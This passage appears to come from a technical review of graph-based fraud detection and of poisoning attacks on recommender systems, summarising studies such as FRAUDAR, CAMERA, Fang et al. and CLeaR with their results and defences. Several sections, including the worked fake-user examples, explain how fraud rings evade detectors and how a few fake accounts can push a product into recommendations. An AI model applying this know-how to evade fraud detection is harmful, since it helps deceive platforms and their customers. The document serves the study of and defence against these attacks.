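If a fraudulent block is more than twice as dense as every honest one, the set returned by FRAUDAR, the detector from Hooi and colleagues, must include at least part of it. A ring that is less dense than the densest honest group may escape entirely. On TripAdvisor data, Hooi and colleagues judged that even a block with 5% of its possible edges would stand out. For 50 accounts and 100 hotels, that is 250 reviews, or five per account.

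The bound limits fraud per account and customer but not total fraud. A thousand accounts that all follow the same customer and nobody else form a block with less than one edge per node, which is as sparse as a connected block can be. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* also describes FRAUDAR as susceptible to reduced synchrony, in which fake accounts share fewer targets. Fraudsters who avoid FRAUDAR this way need more accounts to produce the same number of reviews or followers, so the protection is most useful where accounts are expensive.

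Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR against camouflage by planting 200 fake accounts and 200 products in a sample of Amazon reviews. FRAUDAR identified the fraud with an F1 score above 0.95 once the planted block had 4% of its possible edges. This held without camouflage and with camouflage that was random, aimed at popular products or taken from real users' histories. The blocks were conspicuous, however, because a 4% block adds 1,600 fake reviews to a sample with only about 2,400 genuine ones.

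Hooi and colleagues also ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 Twitter graph of 41.7 million users, without planting any fraud in it. FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible edges between the two groups. The researchers checked random samples by hand, without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had picked. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the accounts FRAUDAR picked had also advertised follower-buying services, which almost none of the comparison accounts had done. This is good evidence that FRAUDAR finds real fraud in a large graph, but not that it resists real camouflage, because nobody knows how much camouflage those accounts used or which other rings FRAUDAR missed.

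### Camouflage in real data

Researchers often infer camouflage when fraudsters have honest neighbours. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) measured how often linked nodes in real fraud data had the same label. The rate was high only for links between reviews by the same user. It was below 20% for the other types of link, which the paper treats as successful camouflage.

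Part of this has a simpler explanation. Fraudsters are a small minority, so even links formed at random would mostly connect them to honest people. Some links also form without the fraudster choosing them, for example when a graph connects all reviews of a restaurant from the same month.

The production example in *Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* is similarly ambiguous. A new fraudulent account joined the same group as a verified fraudster, and six detectors scored it from 36 to 61 out of 100. The paper calls this camouflage and reports it in about 20% of financial fraud cases. But the new account shared details with a known fraudster, which looks more like carelessness than disguise.

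In *CAMERA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied fraudsters who write like ordinary users. Their unsupervised detector uses a language model to turn each account's text into a vector. It then measures how far the account departs from its neighbours, from typical text and from the average account, and learns how much weight to give each comparison. For each graph, the table compares the detector's AUROC, in percent, with the best result from nine other unsupervised detectors. AUROC is the probability that a random fraudster gets a higher score than a random honest account, so guessing would give 50%.

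| Graph | CAMERA | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.1 | 64.1 |
| Instagram | 58.2 | 54.4 |
| Amazon Video | 63.1 | 58.1 |
| Yelp | 61.7 | 48.6 |

CAMERA scored highest on every graph, but no method scored well enough for a fraud team to act on its ranking alone. On Instagram, eight of the nine competitors scored below 50, so they tended to rank the labelled accounts as more normal than the rest. Six of the nine ran out of memory on Yelp.

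Comparing accounts with their neighbours still helped even though the text was misleading. Without that comparison, CAMERA's score on Reddit fell from 65.1 to 55.7. The best settings varied greatly between graphs, from 15 rounds of training on two of them to 1,200 on Reddit, and a team without labels would have little basis for choosing them. Pan and colleagues did not test an attacker who changes edges in response to CAMERA.

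The labels in these datasets show that some accounts resemble honest ones, but not whether the resemblance was deliberate. Chen and colleagues found more direct signs of evasion in their malware data. In normal operation, the malware Pykspa looked up two sets of generated names along with a list of harmless ones, a pattern much like the researchers' own noise attack. The extra lookups may also have helped the malware detect a security analyst, who might answer a lookup that would normally fail. Some of the new malware families evaded the rebuilt classifier by adding an extra part to their domain names, until Chen and colleagues retrained it. The researchers considered these real attempts to be at an early stage.

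### Simulated camouflage on Ethereum and Reddit

*Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) detects new fraudulent accounts by checking whether their features fit those of their neighbours. People who deal with each other tend to develop related patterns of behaviour, and a new account has no such history. The detector learns how neighbours' features are related from accounts presumed honest. It scores an account by how much better the model explains its features when also given the average features of its neighbours, and flags accounts where the improvement is small.

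The attacks were simulated on a graph of 153,000 Ethereum wallets, 0.7% of them labelled as phishing, and a graph of 11,000 Reddit users, 3.3% of them banned. The attacker creates one account and chooses its features and links but cannot change existing accounts. This is closer to real fraud than most benchmarks, which let the attacker choose edges freely.

Among accounts that copied honest features, the detector caught 100% on Ethereum and 98% on Reddit, with the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of honest accounts. These accounts may have been easier to catch than real ones, because Bayram and Cordy replaced the features of the accounts' neighbours with random noise, whereas a real new account has real neighbours. In a harder test, the attacker linked to the ten honest accounts with the most connections, and the detection rates were 97% on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit.

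The detector fails once an attacker gains enough genuine neighbours. When Bayram and Cordy gradually shifted the simulated neighbourhood from revealing to honest-looking, detection fell below 50% once the honest-looking share reached about 0.56 on Ethereum and 0.58 on Reddit. Since the detector averages over neighbours, a wallet with ten revealing neighbours would need about 13 honest-looking ones to reach that point. Detection of attackers linked to popular Ethereum accounts also fell, from 97% to 39%, when fraudulent accounts made up 10% of the supposedly honest training data.

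Bayram and Cordy also built attacks from the features of real phishing wallets, and the detector caught all of them. Two supervised networks detected between 81% and 89% of the wallets. These results are not directly comparable, because the attacks again gave the wallets artificial neighbourhoods, while the supervised networks scored the wallets with their original links.

### What edge changes cost a real attacker

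Most benchmark attackers see the whole graph, but the DNS study shows that a group can evade a detector without seeing it, by adding decoys or by guessing how far to reduce its shared activity. Attackers can also exploit FRAUDAR's main weakness without seeing the graph, by spreading the work over more accounts. The precise results of BinarizedAttack depend on full knowledge of the graph, although the ring of 11 example suggests that simple local changes can achieve much of the same effect.

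Whether a fraudster can delete edges depends on how far back the detector's data goes. Pleiades builds a new graph every day, so an infected computer can remove an edge by not repeating a lookup, which makes an attack that relies on deletions realistic. Trades on Polymarket are permanent. A near-complete group there can still dilute its pattern by adding edges, but a ring that needs to remove old edges has to abandon its wallets and start again with new ones.

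The cost of an edge also varies greatly. A failed DNS lookup costs almost nothing, and the main risk is attracting attention, whereas a wash trader can lose money on deals with outsiders. Chen and colleagues point out that some edges are essential to the crime. A malicious email attachment cannot infect a computer unless the computer reads the file, so the attacker cannot remove that step from a graph of system activity. They measured the burden on the attacker in lost connections and conspicuous lookups, and Zhu and colleagues counted edge flips. Neither study gives a monetary cost, so a fraud team cannot use their budgets to determine whether an attack would be profitable.

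Fraudsters normally control only edges that touch their own accounts, so they can't change many of the edges available to BinarizedAttack and the restricted benchmark attackers described earlier. FRAUDAR's camouflage and the simulated attacks on Ethereum stay within this limit.

In one respect, real fraudsters are stronger than benchmark attackers, who have a fixed budget of edge flips on a fixed set of nodes. Fraudsters can open new accounts and try again. When an account is banned, its owner learns that something went wrong, even if the detector is secret, and can use a different pattern in the next attempt. Attacks on recommenders that use fake users also rely on being able to open new accounts.

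Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect the attacker. An infected computer has to stay hidden every day, and node2vec produces different random walks each time it runs. If a pattern escaped detection half the time, independently each day, it would stay hidden for ten days only about one time in a thousand. A seller of fake reviews, by contrast, may need an account to survive only until the customer has paid.

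## Evidence from recommendation systems

A recommender uses the recorded behaviour of all users to choose items for each person, so a seller who adds clicks through fake accounts may get a product shown to other users.

### From clicks to a graph

A recommendation system's user records form a graph with users on one side and items on the other. An edge links each user to every item they clicked, bought or rated. A random walk goes from an item to one of its users, then to another of that user's items. Items that are often connected by these walks are good candidates to recommend together.

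Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that uses such walks directly. To serve user $u$, it starts a walk at $u$ and jumps back there with probability $\alpha$ at every step. The long-run probabilities of being at each node satisfy

$$p_u = (1-\alpha)\,Q^{\top} p_u + \alpha\, e_u,$$

where $Q_{xy}$ is the probability of stepping from $x$ to $y$, in proportion to the rating, and $e_u$ puts all probability on $u$. (The printed equation leaves out the transpose.) The system recommends the items with the highest probabilities that $u$ has not yet rated. According to Fang and colleagues, eBay and Huawei's app store have both deployed graph-based recommenders.

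Large shops can't run these walks while a customer waits. *Large Scale Product Graph Construction for Recommendation in E-commerce* explains that shops usually prepare a ranked list of related products for every product in advance.

### Alibaba's item graph

*Billion-scale Commodity Embedding for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described how the company selected candidate items to recommend on Taobao, its largest shopping site, which then had a billion users and two billion items. The system cuts each user's history into one-hour sessions. If someone views item $i$ and then item $j$ in a session, it adds 1 to the weight of a directed edge from $i$ to $j$. DeepWalk runs on this item graph, choosing each step with probability proportional to the edge weights, and the items whose vectors have the highest dot products become candidates. A separate neural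 network ranks the candidates for each customer.

In a seven-day test on Taobao's home page in November 2017, the plain DeepWalk version got fewer clicks than the older method, which counted how often the same users chose two items. The versions that beat the older method also learned vectors for each item's shop, brand, category and other attributes, and averaged them with the item's own vector. In the best version, the item's own vector usually had the largest weight, followed by the shop's.

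These attributes limit what fake clicks can do, because clicks alone don't change a product's shop or category. However, a new item with no clicks gets the average of its attribute vectors, so a seller could move the item's vector just by mislabeling its brand. Taobao may have replaced this system since 2018.

### How a few fake users redirect a walk

Suppose 98 real customers have each clicked a popular item and four other items, but none has clicked the item a seller wants to promote. The seller creates fake users who click only the popular item and the promoted one. The table gives the probability that a two-step walk from the popular item ends at the promoted item and, for comparison, at an item that ten of the real customers clicked.

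| Fake users | Promoted item | Promoted item, if each fake user also clicks eight others | Item shared with ten real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Five fake users are enough for the promoted item to overtake the item with ten real users, because a walk that reaches a fake user has a one-in-two chance of going on to the promoted item, while a walk that reaches a real customer is split among five items. If the fake users also click other items to disguise themselves, the link to the promoted item weakens, unless those items are also popular and serve as further bridges. For an item with 98,000 real customers, the seller would need a thousand times as many fake users to get the same probabilities.

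In Alibaba's item graph, one account can add to the same edge many times. Suppose real customers have moved from a popular item to other items 10,000 times, including 1,000 times to a genuine substitute. After 100 fake moves to a promoted item, a random walk at the popular item goes next to the promoted item about 1% of the time and to the substitute about 10% of the time. But DeepWalk's vectors reflect how often two items appear together in walks relative to chance. If the promoted item has no other traffic and the substitute has a total edge weight of 5,000, the ratio of observed to expected appearances with the popular item is five times as high for the promoted item as for the substitute, using the formula for a window of 1 and ignoring edge directions. A few fake clicks may therefore be enough to put an obscure product on the candidate list, although the ranking network can still put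 it last.

Click farms have exploited this weakness on Taobao. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the method "Ride Item's Coattails". Fake clicks create a false association between popular products and low-quality ones, so the recommender boosts sales of the low-quality products.

### Fake visits on live services

Yang, Gong and Cai introduced the attack to the research literature in 2017 as fake co-visitation. They tried it on sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp, as Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *IndirectAD*. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) later tested the attack on four services in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*. They chose pairs of similar items and had a program repeatedly visit both items of a pair in the same session, usually for a week.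 An attack counted as successful if the target item appeared in the recommendations on the other item's page.

| Service | Pairs in each test | Success for everyone, anonymous visits | Success for the logged-in visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 50 | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao | 50 | 30% | 44% |
| YouTube | 100 | 7% | 68% |
| Yelp | 50 | 0% | 4% |

Only the anonymous visits show whether an attacker can change what strangers see. On YouTube, this worked mainly for obscure videos. The pages where it succeeded averaged about 76,000 views, compared with 2.4 million for all the pages tried. In the 360 App Market, it also worked on apps with more than ten million downloads.

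The Taobao result is little evidence about whether fake visits can link a product to a bestseller, because the products whose pages were used in the anonymous test averaged 2.4 sales. The attacked list also showed only products from the same seller, so a fraudster could not have used it to link a product to a rival's. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were already alike and report no comparison with similar pairs that received no fake visits, so some of the targets might have appeared during the week anyway.

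Actions such as likes and comments had more effect than visits. When nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in a pair, 15 of 100 YouTube targets appeared in everyone's recommendations. Attacks on a person's own home page easily influenced YouTube accounts with little viewing history, but none of 50 targets appeared on Taobao, because the site used that space for items it wanted to promote.

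The researchers imagined an attacker who controls a public Wi-Fi router and alters unencrypted web pages so that real people's browsers make hidden visits. This would get around checks on new accounts, but encrypted connections make it very difficult.

### Fake users against a random-walk recommender

Fang and colleagues optimized fake users to attack the random-walk recommender. Each fake user gives the target item the top rating and rates ten other items as filler. The attack adds fake users one at a time. To choose each user's filler items, it treats the ratings as continuous, uses gradient descent to minimize a loss that falls as the target rises in real users' recommendation lists, and keeps the ten items with the largest weights. It then draws each filler rating from a distribution fitted to that item's real ratings, so that the rating looks ordinary.

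The attack was tested on 943 users of a film-rating site and 5,073 users of Amazon's video shop. The table shows the percentage of real users whose ten recommendations included the target, averaged over ten random targets. The simple attack picks its filler items at random.

| Fake users, as a share of real ones | Films, simple | Films, optimised | Amazon video, simple | Amazon video, optimised |
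|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 3.77 | 6.25 |
| 3% | 0.38 | 1.34 | 14.56 | 18.28 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 1.68 | 26.92 | 29.66 |

Amazon video looks far more vulnerable, but the same percentage of fake users is a much larger attack there relative to the number of ratings an item usually has. One per cent is 51 fake users on Amazon video, where the average item has 4.5 ratings, so the attack gives the target more than ten times the usual number. On the film site, one per cent is nine fake users, and the average film has 59 ratings. A seller on a site with many rarely rated items may therefore not need to optimise the attack.

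The paper's most striking result is from Amazon video, where an attack with 1% fake users raised the share of users who saw an unpopular item from 0.01% to 5.8%, a 580-fold increase. On the film site, the same attack raised the share from zero to 0.42%, or about four people.

The attack also transferred to matrix factorisation, which predicts ratings from short user and item vectors without random walks. On Amazon video, 1% fake users raised the hit rate from 0.01% to 41.6%. Simple fake users did about as well, at 41.4%, so the graph-based optimisation does not explain this success.

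Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise fake users by their ratings, using examples from the same attack. With 3% fake users on Amazon video, the classifier reduced the attack's hit rate from 18.3% to 10.3% but didn't stop it. It missed a third of the fake users and wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones, so roughly 370 real users were removed along with 100 fake ones.

### Attacks and defences of 2025 and 2026

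Recent attacks use fewer accounts. Mao and colleagues limited their fake accounts to between 0.05% and 0.1% of users and automated the choice of the popular item. Their attack tests which "trigger" item is easiest to promote to a chosen group of users, then creates fake users that promote the trigger and also have the target item in their profiles. The recommenders were not graph-based, but they learned from the same co-clicks.

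On Amazon book data, ten fake users put the target item in the top 20 for 1.14% of a group of users with similar tastes, while an earlier attack with the same budget reached none of them. The hit rates reported for this group are all multiples of 1 in 1,050, so 1.14% probably means 12 users. That is a poor return on ten fake accounts unless the accounts are very cheap. For a random third of all users, the rate was 0.40%.

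Mao and colleagues also tried to detect their fake users. An existing detector got an AUROC of at most 0.22, which they present as a failure to flag the attack. However, a defender who reversed the detector's ranking would get at least 0.78. A simple check for unusual pairs of items got 0.72 when every fake user contained both the trigger and the target. When only 30% of the fake users contained both, the check got 0.61, and the attack lost almost half of its effect.

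Some newer recommenders add contrastive learning to the user–item graph. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* that these models are easier to manipulate into promoting a chosen item than LightGCN, the graph network they extend. In LightGCN, popular items and active users cluster together, and obscure items lie far away. Contrastive training spreads the embeddings more evenly, which helps genuine niche products but also brings a fraudster's obscure item closer to many users.

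Their attack, CLeaR, increases this spreading while raising the target items' scores. The attacker controls fake accounts equal to 1% of users and knows the model's parameters. Their defence, SIM, applies the low-rank reconstruction described earlier to the item vectors. It treats items with unusually large reconstruction errors as suspicious and trains the model to move them away from their most similar users. GraphRfi, an older defence, identifies suspicious users instead. The table gives the percentage of real users who saw a target item among 50 recommendations from XSimGCL, one of the contrastive models.

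| Data | Random fake users | CLeaR | CLeaR against GraphRfi | CLeaR against SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan (film ratings) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 1.34 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| Gowalla (visits to places) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Even the full attack reached few people. On DouBan, 28 fake accounts got the targets recommended to about ten of 2,831 users. SIM worked well on two of the datasets but barely helped on Epinions, where most users and items have so few links that separating an item from its closest users also breaks genuine connections. CLeaR is older than SIM, so these results don't show how well SIM would work against an attacker who also tries to keep the targets' reconstruction errors low.

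In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well an existing attack, RevAdv, transfers to other models on a dataset of a million film ratings. RevAdv raised the targets' hit rate by 32% on the matrix factorisation model used as its surrogate, and by 22% and 18% on two graph-based models, LightGCN and the contrastive model SGL.

Their own method, SharpAP, tries to close this gap by making the attacker's task harder during planning. It trains the surrogate and then shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack. Finally, it adjusts the fake users to succeed even against this shifted model:

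$$\min_{R_f}\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*} + \delta), \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta; R_f).$$

Here $R_f$ is the fake users' clicks, $\theta$ is the surrogate's parameters and $\delta$ is the shift. Xie and colleagues report that this made attacks transfer significantly better on three datasets. The shifted model still has the surrogate's structure, though, so the method doesn't directly prepare the attack for a different kind of recommender.

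Attacks on generative recommenders, which produce the next item from a user's history, also rely on popular items. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attacker who adds a small share of fake histories and sees only the catalogue and the system's recommendations. By default, the attack uses popular items as triggers.

### Promoting one item or degrading everyone's recommendations

A promotion attack can succeed without affecting the scores a platform usually monitors. XSimGCL's recall (the share of users' held-out items that it recommended) stayed between 14.2% and 14.9% under six attacks on DouBan. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as typically stealthier and more harmful in practice for this reason.

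Degrading everyone's recommendations takes far more effort than promoting one product. Alibaba built its graph from about 600 billion log entries covering three months, and one of its spam rules removed any account with more than 3,500 clicks in that time. An attacker would need about 1.7 million accounts at that limit to make up even 1% of the log. By contrast, if customers had gone from a bestseller to another product a million times, six accounts clicking back and forth between the bestseller and a promoted product could divert 1% of the walks leaving the bestseller. Another rule would easily catch such repetitive accounts, but an attacker could spread the clicks over a few thousand accounts, which is still far fewer than a general attack would need.

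Few people would benefit from the general attack. Sellers on the site depend on its recommendations, so they would lose customers too. A competing platform or an extortionist might gain, and users might do it as a protest. A seller who wants to hurt a particular rival could more easily promote other items, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, pushes the rival's product down. The seller would still have to promote several items at once, since a product in third place drops out of a top-ten list only when eight others overtake it.

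People can also add false clicks to protect their privacy. A classifier can infer someone's gender, political views or location from their ratings. Fang and colleagues cite a defence that adds carefully chosen noise to those ratings to prevent this. The noise enters the same graph as a fraudster's clicks, but it is meant to disguise one person's profile, not to change what other people see.

### What platforms can check

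Real platforms limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and they can look for bots and implausible timing. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests include none of these obstacles and therefore don't show how the attack would perform on an industrial platform. Attackers can get around some of these obstacles. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which half of the hijacked computers maintained fewer than ten fake accounts each, which makes the accounts harder to detect by address.

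Alibaba's published filters were simple. Besides the limit on clicks, they removed clicks followed by a stay of less than a second and accounts that had bought 1,000 items in under three months. They also removed items that sellers had edited into completely different products. This would stop a seller from collecting clicks with one product and then swapping in another.

Zhang and colleagues recommend detecting fake visits by looking for many users at one internet address who all do the same thing, such as watching the same video. Earlier proposals included tests that distinguish people from programs and separate treatment of registered and anonymous visitors. Yelp's resistance shows that a live service can block simple fake visits, although the experiment could not show which of Yelp's checks blocked them.

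Frequent retraining helps both the platform and attackers. Alibaba could process three months of logs and compute new vectors in under six hours. Old fake clicks dropped out after three months, so a seller had to keep paying for new ones, but new fake clicks could take effect within a day. Most benchmarks train the model once on a fixed dataset, so they don't measure the attacker's continuing cost or the time a platform has to react.

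Platforms can also use signals outside the graph. Alibaba's ranking network could still reject a product after fake clicks had pushed it into the candidate list. Purchases cost more to fake than clicks, and customers who ignore or return a promoted product provide evidence against it. Written reviews are a weaker safeguard because attackers can generate them too. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) presents an attack that gives each fake user plausible written reasons for its ratings, to avoid detection and to persuade customers who read them.
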